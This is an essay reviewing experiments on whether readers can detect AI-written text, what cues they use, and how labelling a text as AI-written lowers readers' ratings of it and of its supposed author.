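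Participants found the human passage easier to read in only about 30 percent of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one. Without feedback, they identified the human passage 55.4 percent of the time. Their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed easier as when the AI passage did. Given the overall accuracy, this implies that they were right in roughly 85 percent of pairs where the human passage seemed easier and 43 percent of pairs where the AI passage did.

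With feedback, overall accuracy rose to 65.1 percent and the odds ratio fell to 3.4, which implies accuracy of roughly 82 percent when the human's passage was easier to read and 58 percent when the AI's was. Nearly all of the improvement came from pairs in which the AI's passage was easier to read. Participants with feedback still held the assumption to some extent, but it misled them less.

Both groups found the AI passage easier to read about equally often, so feedback apparently changed what participants concluded from easy reading but not how readable they found the passages. This suggests that participants inferred authorship at least partly from readability. If suspecting an AI had made passages seem harder to read, the feedback group, who identified more of the AI passages, should have found fewer of them easy. Feedback also taught participants to use other signs, which alone would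 make readability matter less and may explain some of the change.

In the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, feedback did not help readers judge who wrote freelancer profiles, perhaps because the models were trained on real profiles and their text differed from human text in fewer reliable ways.

### Better answers that readers correctly attributed to a machine

In the poetry experiments, readers preferred the machine's work and mistook it for a person's. Readers in a study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, also preferred the machine's work but recognised it as a machine's. The researchers collected students' explanations of why certain acts, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. For each of ten acts, they paired the best student answer with GPT-4's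 first answer and corrected the grammar of both.

A group of 286 American adults first compared the answers without being told that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed it. They favoured GPT-4's answers on seven of ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness, but had no reliable preference on compassion, emotion or bias. The researchers then told them that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and participants correctly identified it about 71 percent of the time. They would have scored below 50 percent if they had assumed that the better answer was the human one.

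Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4's answers because they were better. They don't report testing whether people who preferred GPT-4's answer in a particular pair were more likely to identify it, and one of their comparisons counts against the idea. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on moral offences such as robbery than on breaches of convention such as the T-shirt, but they identified them slightly less often on the moral offences, at about 70 percent compared with 73. This is weak evidence because there were only five pairs of each kind.

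When participants explained how the answers differed, about 70 percent mentioned word choice, about 70 percent mentioned length, and 48 percent mentioned how rational the explanation was. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer. A formal, thorough style could have made its answers more impressive and easier to recognise, even if no reader reasoned that they were too good for a person.

A smaller study found no link between quality and authorship guesses. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024) used short answers from an earlier survey in which people explained decisions such as whether to buy a used car from a robot. ChatGPT wrote matching answers, and Undetectable.AI reworded them to disguise their origin. Forty-two students, mostly in computer science, rated the quality of all twenty answers and then guessed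 who had written each. They were right 76 percent of the time.

Lebrun and colleagues found no reliable sign that students treated good answers as human, which would have linked high ratings to correct guesses for the human answers and wrong guesses for the AI ones. The study was small, however, and could have missed a modest effect. Some students said they took hard-to-read answers for an AI's. The same belief had misled the Czech readers, but it was correct here because the model's style was heavier. The AI answers averaged 39 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, and the human answers averaged 80. The researchers had left the rewording program at its default "University" reading level.

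### Typing errors

Typing errors lower the quality of a text, but they were not a reliable sign of a human writer in the study by Lebrun and colleagues. Of the 42 students, 22 mentioned spelling and grammar, mostly because they thought an AI would not make mistakes. However, a grammar checker found 13 mistakes in the AI answers and 10 in the human ones. ChatGPT's original answers had none, so the rewording program must have added the mistakes.

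Other readers draw the opposite conclusion from errors, as the profile experiments showed. Researchers who inserted errors on purpose also got mixed results. In *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018) had people question a "chatbot" that was really a researcher sending prepared answers. Typos made the chatbot seem less human. In *Imperfectly Human*, a series of experiments with 3,399 participants in all, Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that a customer service agent who made a typo and then corrected it seemed more human than one who made no typos or left one uncorrected.

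The correction probably accounts for much of the difference. An uncorrected typo could come from a careless person or a faulty program, but someone who goes back to fix a mistake appears to be paying attention. *Beyond Words* (2025) identifies pauses, typos and corrections as behaviour that distinguishes people's typing from ChatGPT's. Readers can see all three in a live chat, but a finished email shows only the errors the writer missed.

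Because the researchers controlled the errors, these experiments show that changing the text changed perceived human-likeness. They do not show that perceived quality was the reason. Other opinions moved in the same direction in both studies. The typos in the 2018 study harmed other perceptions of the chatbot, and the agents that corrected themselves also seemed more helpful. Errors might affect perceived human-likeness directly, or they might change the reader's general opinion of the writer, which then affects perceived human-likeness and those other opinions.

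### Why ratings taken together cannot show which came first

The study of machine translation by Mao and colleagues links quality to human-likeness indirectly, through perceived intelligence. In the study, 306 people saw English passages that a system called TransLingo had supposedly translated into Chinese and back, though the researchers had prepared the results in advance. Participants then rated, in a single survey, the quality of the translations, how intelligent the system was and how far it had humanlike abilities. The researchers modelled these ratings as a chain, with a path of .77 from quality to intelligence and one of .65 from intelligence to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human. In a simple chain, the strongest possible value for each path is 1.

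Three accounts fit these correlations equally well, so the direction of the arrows comes from theory. In the first, a good translation makes the system seem intelligent, which makes it seem human. If quality affects anthropomorphism only through intelligence, the two should correlate at .77 × .65 = .50. In the second, people who see the system as humanlike find it more intelligent and therefore rate its translations more highly. In the third, people first decide how intelligent the system is, and that opinion shapes both other ratings. The second and third accounts also predict a correlation of .50. Mao and colleagues accordingly describe the paths as associations and do not claim that one rating causes another.

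Porter and Machery's participants rated each poem before guessing its author. This order does only a little to keep suspicions about authorship from affecting the ratings, because a reader can suspect a machine from the first line.

The study also measured something narrower than perceived human-likeness. Participants answered four anthropomorphism questions about how smart the system seemed and how well it could understand context, anticipate text and plan, but none about whether it sounded like a person. Two of the four nearly repeat the intelligence questions, which would strengthen the link between the anthropomorphism and intelligence ratings. Participants also knew they were rating a machine translation system, so their answers were not guesses about who wrote the text.

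A comparison of two sets of translations comes closer to testing cause and effect. One set was written to be very easy to read, and the other kept more of the original content. For simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version higher for quality (5.85 against 5.27 out of 7) and for anthropomorphism (6.82 against 5.77 out of 10). For difficult passages from Marcus Aurelius, neither difference was reliable. Easy text usually has an advantage. The stories are an exception, probably because readers had the original beside the translation and could see what was missing. But the researchers tested the two sets in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when people were rapidly becoming familiar with AI, so the groups may have differed in more than the text they saw.

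### When quality points to a person and when to a machine

What readers expect from each possible author probably matters most. Readers seem to take good writing as a sign of a human author when they expect little of the machine, as they did with poetry. They can take it as a sign of a machine when the human alternative is an ordinary writer, such as a student explaining why robbery is wrong. The poetry and moral experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. A direct test would show everyone the same texts, but tell some readers that the human authors were prize-winning writers and others that they were schoolchildren. If the explanation is right, good texts should seem more human to the first group.

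The guess also depends on the kind of quality. Clear images and a definite mood made poems seem human, while readers of the moral answers saw the computer as more rational and less emotional. But in the relationship-advice experiments by Kleinberg and colleagues, more empathic advice from GPT-4o made readers more suspicious, possibly because they had come to expect empathy from chatbots.

Whether readers guess correctly by assuming that the better passage is human depends on their taste. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had postgraduate training in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human authors' writing, while the others more often chose the AI's as better written. Under that assumption, the trained readers would mostly guess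 right and the others mostly wrong. This may be why familiarity with poetry did not help in either poetry experiment, since few of those participants had that much training.

These expectations can change, as the Czech readers' did within 17 pairs of passages. Readers who come to expect good poems from a model will have less reason to think a person wrote a good poem, and they could later suspect that a model wrote the same lines that passed as human in 2024.

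## What readers assume when nobody tells them the source

In most detection experiments, readers thought about authorship because a researcher asked them to. Someone reading a colleague's email is not asked, and may simply assume the sender wrote it. Before the researchers mentioned a machine, almost nobody in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment on moral explanations suspected that one had written any of the text.

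### Emails from Alex

Zhu and Molnar tested this with personal messages. In November 2024 they recruited 647 American adults for a survey on "social perceptions", without mentioning AI. Each participant imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex, all written by ChatGPT and about 230 words long. The emails were a thank-you note from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter and a colleague's feedback on a marketing project.

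One group rated Alex straight away. The others first read a short description of AI chatbots. The researchers then told one of these groups that Alex had written every word, another that a chatbot had written the whole email, and a third that either could have written it. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as friendly, trustworthy and diligent. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score where zero is the average across all participants and one unit is a standard deviation on a single trait.

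| What the researchers told readers | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who knew nothing about the source thought as well of Alex as readers who believed that Alex had written the email. Readers who knew that Alex had used a chatbot thought much less of Alex, so those who knew nothing can't have suspected one.

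Zhu and Molnar used ratings, rather than a direct question, to estimate how likely participants thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They assumed that an unsure reader's impression is an average of the impressions formed by readers who are sure of the source, weighted by how likely each source seems. The estimate for the "could be either" group is (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 19 percent. For the uninformed group it is roughly zero, and at most about 6 percent given the margin of error.

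Zhu and Molnar point out that readers may have been more suspicious than their ratings imply, but gave Alex the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation seems worse than being fooled. People may also prefer to think well of those around them. Participants guessed that 42 percent of Americans had used a chatbot for messages to others at least once, but that only 34 percent of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had.

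Merely raising the possibility of AI lowered the ratings from 0.43 to 0.13, which suggests that the uninformed readers had not been thinking about it. But some of the drop may have occurred because readers who were told that an email "could be entirely generated" by a chatbot reasonably took this as a hint that it was.

Zhu and Molnar call their readers "blissfully ignorant", partly because 46 percent of the sample had used a chatbot to write or edit a message at least once in the previous two weeks. But the average was only 2.25 days out of 14 (16 percent), including light editing, so readers who put the chance of a fully AI-written email at 19 percent were not obviously naive. The label fits the uninformed group better, since their ratings imply almost no suspicion.

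*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that Zhu and Molnar ran seven months later with 654 other adults. This time the messages were a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. The uninformed group again judged the sender as favourably as the group that believed a human had written the messages, and assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort. Molnar adds in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised its use slightly less when they knew about it, but were no more likely to suspect it when they didn't know.

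The two experiments are good evidence about how people first read an ordinary message, but weaker evidence about real correspondence, because the participants only imagined Alex and had nothing at stake. The experiments also measured opinions of the sender, and Molnar told Dolan that the study did not measure how people judge the text itself.

Suspicion probably depends on the setting. Molnar started the project after noticing that university teachers, whose job now includes looking for AI in students' work, were far warier than other people. Heavy AI users were no more suspicious than others, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Molnar plans to test whether high stakes or a bad personal experience does. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that audiences did not suspect AI in professional-quality public health messages when nobody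 disclosed it.

### Readers who chose an author from a list

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked readers who had written a text, but did not make AI the obvious topic. In one experiment, Americans read an argument for banning assault weapons, written by either an ordinary person or a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. They then picked the most likely author from a list: an adult, a group of people, an expert, an intelligent adolescent, a young child, an AI program or "other".

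Of those who had read a model's argument, 5.6 percent chose the AI program as the source, compared with 5.3 percent of those who had read a person's argument. The readers were therefore no better at spotting the model than if they had ignored the text. Both groups also chose the AI program much less often than the 14 percent expected from picking at random among the seven options.

Readers did notice differences between the texts. In both this experiment and a similar one on smoking bans, they thought whoever wrote the model's arguments was better informed, more logical and less angry. Only the assault-weapons experiment included a question about storytelling, and there readers also thought the writer told fewer vivid stories. The model also almost never wrote "I". Readers seem to have attributed all of this to the kind of person who was writing, so a reader can notice the features that separate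 a model's text from a person's without concluding that a machine wrote it.

The 94 percent figure may not hold for later readers. Bai and colleagues collected their data in November and December 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, when few people had seen a machine write a fluent argument. The list of options also affects the figure, because six of the seven did not mention AI. Trainee teachers in a later German experiment had three options and chose the language model 29 percent of the time.

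### Sorting by source without a prompt

Even when the source is in plain view, readers may not register whether it is a person or a machine. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) at the University of Mannheim tested this with a memory task. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine researching for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites carried AI-written content, like a chatbot, and three carried human-written content, like an online encyclopedia, but the researchers didn't point this out. Later, in a surprise test, they mixed the statements with 42 new ones and asked which website, if any, each had come from.

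People's wrong answers can show whether they remembered the type of source. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT's site that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. If they forget the site but remember that it was an AI, they will guess one of the three AI sites. If they remember nothing about the source, they will guess among all six. Two of the five wrong answers are AI sites, so about 40 percent of their mistakes will be in the right category by chance. A higher share means that people remembered the category.

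Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory for whether a site was human-written or AI-written from guessing and from memory for the statements themselves. When participants recognised a statement from a human-written site but had forgotten which site, they remembered that the site was human-written in an estimated 12 percent of cases. For statements from AI-written sites, the equivalent estimate was zero.

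The participants recognised the statements well but remembered the exact website only 1 to 5 percent of the time. They may have ignored sources altogether, so the result doesn't quite show that people ignore the difference between AI and human sources in particular. They also had little reason to care who wrote trivia. People care much more about who wrote an apology they receive, but nobody has run this memory test with personal messages.

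### Specialists who know what to look for

Readers who study machine text are at the other extreme. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 19 of them judge texts in their native languages, drawn from 16 datasets in nine languages. All worked on language technology, and they ranged from final-year undergraduates with a year or two of research on detection to postdoctoral researchers. Their accuracy averaged 87.6 percent across almost 9,000 examples and 11 models, but it varied very widely.

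| Texts | How readers saw them | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Russian news | In pairs | 100% |
| English summaries of peer reviews | In pairs | 99.8% |
| Chinese student essays | In pairs | 98.0% |
| Hindi news | In pairs | 85.2% |
| Russian academic summaries | One at a time | 80.0% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | In pairs | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | In pairs | 50.7% |
| Arabic tweets | One at a time | 50.1% |

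In most of the tests, readers saw one human text and one model text side by side, which is easier than judging a text alone. In about half of them, readers also saw some examples beforehand. The tweets came closest to everyday reading because they were short and had no comparison text. The one specialist who judged them often assumed a human author. For tweets in Gulf Arabic, this reader attributed 81 percent of the human-written ones to people, but also 73 percent of GPT-4o's.

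Human texts were recognizable by their exact names, dates and figures, and by details of local culture and religion. They also varied more in length, structure and mood. Model text was tidy and generic, and in languages other than English it sometimes included English words. Readers could also identify some texts by formatting alone, without judging the style. Models often left symbols such as asterisks in their output, while the human texts tended to be plain blocks, possibly because somebody had stripped the formatting when compiling the dataset.

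The specialists then wrote new prompts that told the models to avoid these faults, and the same people judged the new texts from 13 of the datasets. Accuracy fell in all 13, to an average of 72.5 percent. The earlier average of 87.6 percent covers all 16 datasets, so the size of the drop is approximate. The new prompts made the Kazakh articles less repetitive and added dates and names, but the models still supplied little cultural detail, and their peer-review summaries stayed formulaic.

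Wang and colleagues wanted to know how well people could do at best, so their figure of 87.6 percent is not an estimate of the public's accuracy, and they don't claim that it is. The figure is uncertain even for specialists, because in 16 of the 21 tests a single person made all the judgments. The 100 percent score for Russian news, for example, came from one doctoral student.

### Did the specialists like what they recognised?

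Ten of the annotators also chose which text they preferred, for texts from six of the datasets. They could pick the human text, the model's original text, its improved text or none of them, and they picked the human text about half the time.

Annotators' preferences seemed to depend on whether they could tell which text was human. The specialists who read Chinese essays and answers from the question site Zhihu were nearly always right about the source, and they generally preferred the human text. The Russian reader who identified every news article correctly preferred the human articles, while two less accurate colleagues preferred the model's. Annotators had been less accurate on Arabic tweets and on Russian and Arabic summaries, and they chose a model's text at least two thirds of the time for these. Wang and colleagues suggest that people favour writing by their peers when they recognise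 it and otherwise tend to prefer the machine's.

The second half of that claim is weaker than it sounds. Two of the three texts came from a model, so an annotator choosing at random would pick a model's text two thirds of the time. Results near that level are compatible with indifference. Choosing the human text half the time overall, however, is well above the one third expected by chance.

The first half has a different problem. The datasets differ in much more than how easy the human text is to spot. Sincerity and a good story improve a student essay, while a summary only needs to be clear and complete. The annotators complained that the models' essays were shallow and disjointed. Those faults made the essays easy to recognise but also made them worse, so the annotators could have preferred the human essays without caring who wrote them. Chinese readers judged the essays, while Russian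 or Arabic readers judged the summaries, so differences between a handful of people could also account for some of the pattern.

One result suggests that readers do not always prefer human writers. On emotional questions from Zhihu, about topics such as breakups and depression, three of four annotators preferred the model's answers. Some of the human answers were mean-spirited. If the annotators recognised the sources as easily as they did for other Zhihu questions, they preferred the model's sympathetic answers even though they knew a model had written them.

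### Trainee teachers and their feedback

Comparing texts of the same kind removes many of these differences. In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) gave 273 trainee teachers at a German university a flawed learning goal for a maths lesson on right-angled triangles and the Pythagorean theorem, along with one feedback message about it. They drew the message at random from 30, ten each by experts, fellow students and ChatGPT. The trainees guessed which of the three sources had written it, rated it as if it concerned their own work, and rewrote the goal.

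Readers correctly identified peer feedback 46 percent of the time, expert feedback 40 percent and ChatGPT's feedback 36 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Of the 85 who guessed the source of ChatGPT's feedback, 54 thought a person had written it.

The 54 trainees who took ChatGPT's feedback for a person's rated it more highly than those who recognised it. After adjusting for the quality of the message, the results imply that they found it about 1.0 point fairer and 1.5 points more useful on a ten-point scale. Whether they thought the person was an expert or a fellow student made no clear difference.

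Trainees carried out a larger share of the suggestions when the researchers had coded the feedback as better, but their beliefs about the source had no detectable effect on that share. Those beliefs had little chance to affect it, because the trainees were instructed to implement the suggestions rather than their own ideas and could see the feedback on screen while they wrote. The analysis also covered only 160 of the trainees, so the result only tentatively suggests that people complain about a machine's advice but take it anyway.

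### Why the belief may not have caused the rating

Readers who thought a person wrote the feedback could have rated it as fairer even if that belief had no effect on their ratings. Suppose 100 trainees read the same message by ChatGPT. Half find it helpful and rate it 8, and the other half don't and rate it 6. They think about the source only after rating the message, and 70 percent of the satisfied readers guess that a person wrote it, compared with 40 percent of the dissatisfied ones.

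| | Rated it 8 | Rated it 6 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed a person | 35 | 20 | 7.3 |
| Guessed a model | 15 | 30 | 6.7 |

In this invented case, readers who guessed that a person wrote the text rated it 0.6 points higher, but they guessed after rating it, so the guess did not affect the rating. The poetry experiments suggest that real readers do base their guesses on how much they like a text, and a halo effect would add to the gap.

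Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the link could run in either direction when they compare feedback from different sources. They argue that this problem does not affect the comparison within ChatGPT's feedback, since everyone there read messages from the same pool. That seems too strong. A shared pool rules out the possibility that ChatGPT's messages were worse than people's, but not the possibility in the table, where everyone reads the same message and reacts to it differently. Adjusting for quality doesn't help much either, because the researchers' coders scored the messages against a checklist, whereas a trainee's own opinion of the message would sway the trainee's guess.

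The trainees guessed the source before they rated the feedback, but they had already read it and presumably formed an opinion. Trainees who are hard to please might also be quicker to suspect a chatbot, and might give low ratings whoever they think wrote the feedback.

To find out whether belief changes ratings, researchers have to assign readers' beliefs about the source at random. Zhu and Molnar did this by telling some readers that Alex had written the email and others that a chatbot had, so their results do show that the information changed opinions of Alex. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a similar experiment on feedback, in which Mertens and colleagues randomly labelled AI-written messages and teachers rated the ones labelled as AI less credible, useful and fair. Belief therefore probably affected the trainees' ratings too, but it is hard to say how much, because a trainee picking one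 of three options may have had only a hunch, whereas readers who accept a label are sure of the source.

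## How much the real source and the stated source each move ratings

Two 2026 studies varied the real source of a text and its label separately, which avoids the uncertainty about whether the trainee teachers' guesses shaped their ratings or followed from them. In both studies, readers preferred the model's text to the human text and gave lower ratings to text labeled as AI. The real source affected ratings about twice as much as the label did.

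### Relationship advice under true and false labels

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reused texts from the relationship-advice experiments by Kleinberg and colleagues. In those experiments, people and GPT-4 each wrote to a friend facing a possible breakup, with instructions to seem human. The new study used the 50 human and 50 GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had found most human. New participants each read five texts, all under the same label, and rated them from 1 to 5. For overall quality, they rated how far they agreed that they would be satisfied with the advice if they received it.

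The second of two experiments had 500 participants and produced these averages for quality:

| Advice | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.05 |
| Written by a person | 3.46 |
| Labelled human | 3.91 |
| Labelled AI | 3.60 |

The actual source changed ratings by 0.59 points (d = 0.53) and the label changed them by 0.31 (d = 0.26). Each of the four mean ratings averages over the other factor. For instance, the 4.05 for GPT-4's advice combines ratings given under true and false labels.

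The average ratings for the four combinations of real and stated source can be estimated by assuming that the AI label lowers ratings equally for both sources. Festor and colleagues found no reliable evidence against this assumption (p = .096). The overall average is 3.755. Under this assumption, texts labeled as human average 0.155 above their source's average, and texts labeled as AI average 0.155 below it.

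| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.21 | 3.90 |
| A person wrote it | 3.62 | 3.31 |

GPT-4's advice is rated 0.31 points lower when readers learn its source, but it still scores 0.28 points higher than human advice with an honest label. That gap is a little under half of the difference that the text makes.

Festor and colleagues report results for every combination of real and stated source in the first experiment, which had 641 participants, so no such estimate is needed. The experiment also had a group that was told nothing about the source.

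| | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| A person wrote it | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |

With honest labels, participants again rated GPT-4's advice higher, by 0.27 points. The label's effect was smaller than in the second experiment and did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. It may have been smaller because many participants barely noticed the label. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 people who started because they could not correctly recall the stated source. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page beside an icon of a person or a robot, and the share who could not recall the source fell from 31 to 17 percent.

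The ratings without a label were close to those with a human label, as in Zhu and Molnar's email experiment. But the exclusions make this comparison less reliable, because only 155 people remained in the group without a label, compared with 268 in the AI group and 218 in the human group. If the groups started out about equal, half of the unlabelled group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually attentive.

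The label mattered most when participants in the second experiment rated whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to those of the person receiving the advice. The average rating was 3.41 under the human label and 3.08 under the AI label, while the actual source made no detectable difference. The actual source did matter when participants rated whether the author had detected the other person's emotional state. GPT-4's advice scored 4.17 and people's scored 3.50, with no reliable effect of the label. Advice can show that its writer understood someone's feelings, but readers who know the writer is a machine have good reason to doubt that it shares them.

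These experiments also provide evidence on whether readers like text more when it seems more human. The earlier readers had judged the selected human advice more human than GPT-4's, at 4.87 against 4.40 out of 5, but the new readers rated the human advice lower for quality. All 100 pieces seemed very human, however, so the result doesn't show how readers would react to advice that sounded obviously mechanical.

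### Six short stories

Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, found a similar pattern in fiction. They gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories. Human authors had written three and ChatGPT had written the other three on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The researchers told each participant either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and this was sometimes false.

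Participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for how engaging they were than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Believing that a person had written the story added about 3 percent. If a human story labelled as AI scored 100 for quality, the same story labelled as human would score roughly 103, a ChatGPT story labelled as AI 106, and a ChatGPT story labelled as human 109. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the actual ratings were also highest for ChatGPT stories labelled as human.

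In two further experiments, about 900 other people read stories of both kinds and guessed who had written them. They were right 39 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not. This makes the labelling results more credible, because a false label only works if readers believe it, and these readers would have had trouble spotting one.

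Six stories are too few to establish that ChatGPT generally writes better short fiction than people do. Having many readers makes each story's average rating precise, but the study compared only three stories from each source, so one dull human story could account for much of the difference. The estimate of the label's effect is more reliable because the same stories appeared under both labels. Festor and colleagues compared 50 texts from each source, and their analysis accounted for differences between texts, so their estimate of the source effect is more reliable.

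An earlier study found the opposite effect for the real source but a similar effect for the label. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's stories were coherent and nearly as good as human ones overall, but less engaging. Participants also gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI, whether ChatGPT or a person had written them. Models had improved by 2026, but the two studies also used different stories, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results came from better models.

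### Sixteen experiments on the label

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on the disclosure penalty. It reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In almost all of them, participants read a poem or a piece of prose by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a person had, such as "a participant in a prior study".

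The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent, or about 0.3 points for a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-press summary of the research, reports a pooled effect of d = 0.24 and a significant penalty in 14 of the 16 experiments. This effect is small and very close to the 0.26 that Festor and colleagues found for advice. If ratings follow bell curves, a random rating under a human label is higher than a random rating under an AI label about 57 percent of the time.

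Raj and colleagues spent most of the series trying to make the penalty shrink or grow, and nothing worked consistently.

- They thought readers might mind AI authorship less in stories that weren't about people. In one experiment the penalty was indeed smaller for stories about aliens. When they repeated it with new stories, this advantage disappeared.
- They asked some participants to judge a text as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same.
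- They had participants read articles about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI. The articles changed opinions of AI but did not detectably change the penalty.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. This made the penalty larger in one experiment, but not in two attempts to reproduce the result.
- They described the text as a collaboration between a person and an AI. Readers disliked this about as much as text by an AI alone.

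For the last of the 16 experiments, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's writing with five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Saying that an AI had written them lowered their appeal by 0.393 points, and saying that a person had used an AI lowered it by 0.390. The penalty was just as clear for these prize-winning stories, so poor writing can't explain it. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found an "AI penalty" for written communications, both when AI had produced the whole text and when it had only assisted.

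In Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, Berg says "We threw everything at it" and calls the penalty "incredibly 'sticky'". The experiments show that the penalty is hard to eliminate, but they were less able to detect a partial reduction. The final attempt to humanise the AI had 908 participants in four groups, which gives a margin of error of about 0.26 standard deviations on a change in the penalty. That is as large as the average penalty. The experiment on artistic and objective judgments had 3,590 participants and a margin of about 0.13, so changing the instructions could have halved the penalty without producing a significant result.

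Dolan (2026) notes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the participants came from an online platform whose users tend to be comfortable with technology. Data collection ended in June 2024, and people have had far more contact with AI writing since then. The penalty held steady over the 15 months of the series, and the 2026 advice and story studies suggest that it still exists.

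### Why readers mark down the same words

Raj and colleagues' leading explanation is that people see creative work by machines as less authentic and therefore less deserving of appreciation. They tested this by measuring perceived authenticity as a mediator in eight experiments. *The authenticity penalty* gives the pooled result. The AI label lowered evaluations by 0.327 points, and perceived authenticity accounted for 0.292 of those points, or 89 percent. The remaining effect of 0.034 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

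The 89 percent figure is less conclusive than it looks, because someone who disliked a story for any reason might also have rated it as less authentic. "Authentic" can also mean that a real person made something. In that case, the label changes the authenticity rating almost by definition, and calling authenticity the mediator only restates the finding.

In an experiment with narrative prose, the label's penalty disappeared when the researchers controlled for any one of perceived humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness, authenticity or effort. These ratings must overlap a great deal, since five separate causes cannot each produce the whole penalty. Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity as the explanation because it accounted for the penalty in every experiment where they measured it and still predicted evaluations when they controlled for the other mediators. Perceived humanness sometimes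 explained only part of the penalty.

The overlap makes sense if readers treat writing as contact with another person. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* describes writing as a social act through which an author conveys intention, effort and emotion. A reader who learns that a machine wrote a poem about regret may conclude that nobody felt the regret or worked hard on the lines, and could then lower all of the ratings together.

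Researchers could separate these explanations without mentioning AI. They could tell some readers that a human author based a story on painful memories, and tell others that the same author wrote it to order in twenty minutes. If the second description lowered ratings as much as an AI label does, lack of effort or personal meaning could explain the penalty. If it did not, readers would seem to object to the machine itself.

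### When the text matters more, and when the label does

How much the real source affects ratings depends on how different the two sets of texts are. In May 2023, Rachel Son and colleagues surveyed 260 American adults using a story by ChatGPT and a "human" version of it. They made the second by adding metaphors, similes and vivid images to ChatGPT's text, according to the University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts*. Readers understood and engaged with both versions about equally well, but enjoyed a story more when they thought a person had written it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Do People Like Scripts Written by Humans or AI Better* concludes that the label influenced readers more than the story's content did. This was likely, because the two versions shared a plot and much of their wording. The text would probably have mattered much more if the researchers had compared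 ChatGPT with a bad writer or a great one.

The two advice experiments suggest that the label's effect depends partly on how prominent it is. It also depends on what readers are judging. When Zhu and Molnar told people that a chatbot had written an email from Alex, opinions of Alex fell by more than one standard deviation, about five times the average drop in ratings for creative writing. Those readers were judging a person who had apparently used a chatbot to write to a friend or an employer. Readers of a stranger's story have less reason to feel cheated and can still enjoy the plot.

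The label may affect ratings of advice more when the advice concerns the reader's own life. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which participants shared a personal emotional experience and received a reply. Those who believed that an AI had written the reply felt that its author shared their feelings less and cared less about helping. In Festor and colleagues' own experiment, participants judged advice meant for someone else, and the label had no reliable effect on how much the author seemed to care. The results could also differ because Rubin and colleagues measured each kind of empathy with several questions, while Festor and colleagues used one.

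The penalty also applies to practical texts. Festor and colleagues cite research by Reis and colleagues (2024) in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed an AI had helped to produce it. Teachers also rated feedback on learning goals as less useful when it carried an AI label. The penalty is plausibly larger for personal writing, but no experiment here tests this by giving the same readers personal and factual texts under the same labels.

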